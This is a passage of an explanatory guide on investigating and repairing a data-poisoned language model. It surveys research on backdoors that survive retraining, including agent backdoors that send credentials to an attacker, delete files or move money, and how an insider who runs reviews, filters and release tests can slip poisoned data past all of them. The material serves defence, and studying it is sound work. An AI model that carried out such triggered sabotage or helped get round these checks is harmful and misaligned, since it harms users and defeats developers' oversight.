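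Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone stages an incident to make the method blame an innocent data supplier. They conclude that nobody should assign blame without reliable provenance records and confirmation by a person. Even with 98.4% precision, about one flagged example in 60 would be clean, so a single flagged example is weak grounds for suspecting its author. The company can suspend the labeler's access while it investigates, but it should hear her explanation before deciding what happened.

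### Checking other models

The same examples may have gone into other models. Investigators can search the training records for every run that used them, then test each resulting model with the trigger. They should also test models trained on replies or labels from the poisoned model, since a backdoored model can produce bad examples for the next dataset. The account's other contributions should be checked for further sabotage. Lu's kill switch went off after the Ohio company had already found some of his sabotage.

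### Retraining from a trusted snapshot

The company has several ways to repair the model:

| Repair | What the company needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a trusted snapshot | A clean base model and dataset | The dataset still contains poison that investigators missed |
| Train further on clean data | Clean examples | The backdoor survives at a lower rate |
| Unlearn a known backdoor | The trigger | Other backdoors survive |
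| Add a known backdoor, then unlearn it | No knowledge of the original trigger | The original backdoor survives or changes |

Retraining starts from the original base model and the last dataset version from before the poisoning, with later examples added only after someone has checked them. Starting from the poisoned weights would keep whatever the model had already learned. The equation from Souly and colleagues predicts that if investigators found 48 of the 50 poisoned examples, the remaining two would have almost no effect. If they found only 20, the attack's predicted success rate would still be 77%.

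The snapshot can be trusted only if the suspect could not have changed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the people or agents behind an attack may also be able to damage backups or restore contaminated files. The company should therefore check the snapshot's signature against a copy of the log kept elsewhere.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

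*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, suggested that further training was a poor remedy for backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke the bad behavior. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) notes that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

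Later results were less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the models to talk like pirates, which was unrelated to the backdoor, removed it from the larger model and one of the smaller ones. The paper predicts that this would also have worked on the 2024 models, but the replication used a different starting model and possibly a different training algorithm.

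Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested ordinary clean training on software-engineering agents. A certain comment in the code made the agents try to send a file of credentials to an attacker, and the backdoor worked every time at first. The team then trained the agents on 5,000 clean traces, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing software problems. They also tested a backdoor that they had deliberately prepared to last:

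| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after clean traces | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after clean traces | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean traces removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. At 7%, an attacker who enters the trigger 20 times has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

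To prepare the lasting version of the backdoor, an attacker had to control the model's weights before the company began training. A labeler would not have that control, but whoever chooses or supplies the starting model might. Planting the ordinary backdoor in the largest model would also have aroused suspicion, because it cut the share of test problems the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### The August 2026 study of agent backdoors

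Huang and colleagues tested a more targeted repair for a company that does not know the trigger. The company adds a backdoor of its own and trains the model to stop obeying it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the research organization Forethought had suggested a similar experiment with ten known passwords.

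The team used one model, Qwen3-8B, in simulated settings such as banking and office work. The triggers included a user's location, network address or language, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. The original backdoors worked nearly every time. The team then added a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different action. In 15 of 115 experiments the second one did not take hold. The original backdoors in the other 100 fared as follows:

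| Original backdoor after the second was added | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognized the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. A company that stopped at this stage could therefore replace one harmful response with another.

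The team then trained the model to unlearn the second backdoor. When they trained it to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had persisted, so the results may overstate how well the method works on them.

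Planting several backdoors together made them harder to remove. Adding another backdoor erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%). In a separate test, the defender was assumed to know one of the original triggers. Unlearning that backdoor always removed it, along with 52 of the 60 others planted alongside it. At least one of the eight that remained still worked every time.

Whether a backdoor persisted also depended on how the poisoned traces were written. The team replanted five backdoors that had persisted, this time using traces from a different language model. Four of the five disappeared under the same later training, although they had worked just as well at the start. Five cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a backdoor's initial success rate does not show how long it will last.

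Half of the traces used to plant these backdoors were poisoned, so the backdoors may have been stronger than one learned from 50 poisoned examples among 20,000. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors tend to survive clean training better, so the company's backdoor might fade more easily, but neither team tested one like it.

Training a low-rank adapter takes fairly little compute, so the company has little reason to rely on removal alone. It could make the model unlearn the known trigger as a temporary fix while investigators check the data, then retrain from the base model. If the repaired model gives no bad replies to 300 varied prompts containing the trigger, the company can be 95% confident that the trigger works on less than about 1% of such prompts.

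### When one insider can defeat every check

A company doesn't have to rely on one perfect defense. Suppose a reviewer misses 80% of poisoning attempts, a filter misses 70% and a release test misses 60%. These figures are illustrative. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss an attempt is:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%

Together they catch about 66% of attempts, although the best of them alone catches only 40%.

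The multiplication is wrong if the same attempts tend to get past every check. Suppose half of all poisoners know nothing about the checks, while the other half know or administer all three and can always get past them. These invented rates give the same averages as before:

| Poisoner | Reviewer misses | Filter misses | Release test misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows none of the checks | 60% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
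| Knows or administers all three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 80% | 70% | 60% | 52% |

Each check is as good on average as in the first calculation, but 52% of attempts now get past all three, up from 34%. The checks offer no protection against the insider who administers them, because he can choose a friendly reviewer, exempt his own examples from the filter and leave the trigger out of the release test.

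The company can limit this by having different people run the checks and by keeping the details from anyone who supplies data. Forethought suggests that AI developers may need to restrict knowledge of their filters and audits for the same reason. In the first example, if an insider can defeat only the release test, the reviewer and filter still catch 44% of attempts. The checks should also use different evidence, because a filter and a release test that depend on the same language model may overlook the same false answer, even if different people run them.

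Investigations also need separation of duties. An insider who controls the change log, the attribution software and the backups could cast suspicion on a colleague and then restore the poisoned data. Someone outside the data team should hold the copies that investigators use, and nobody whose account could have made the poisoned edits should run the investigation.
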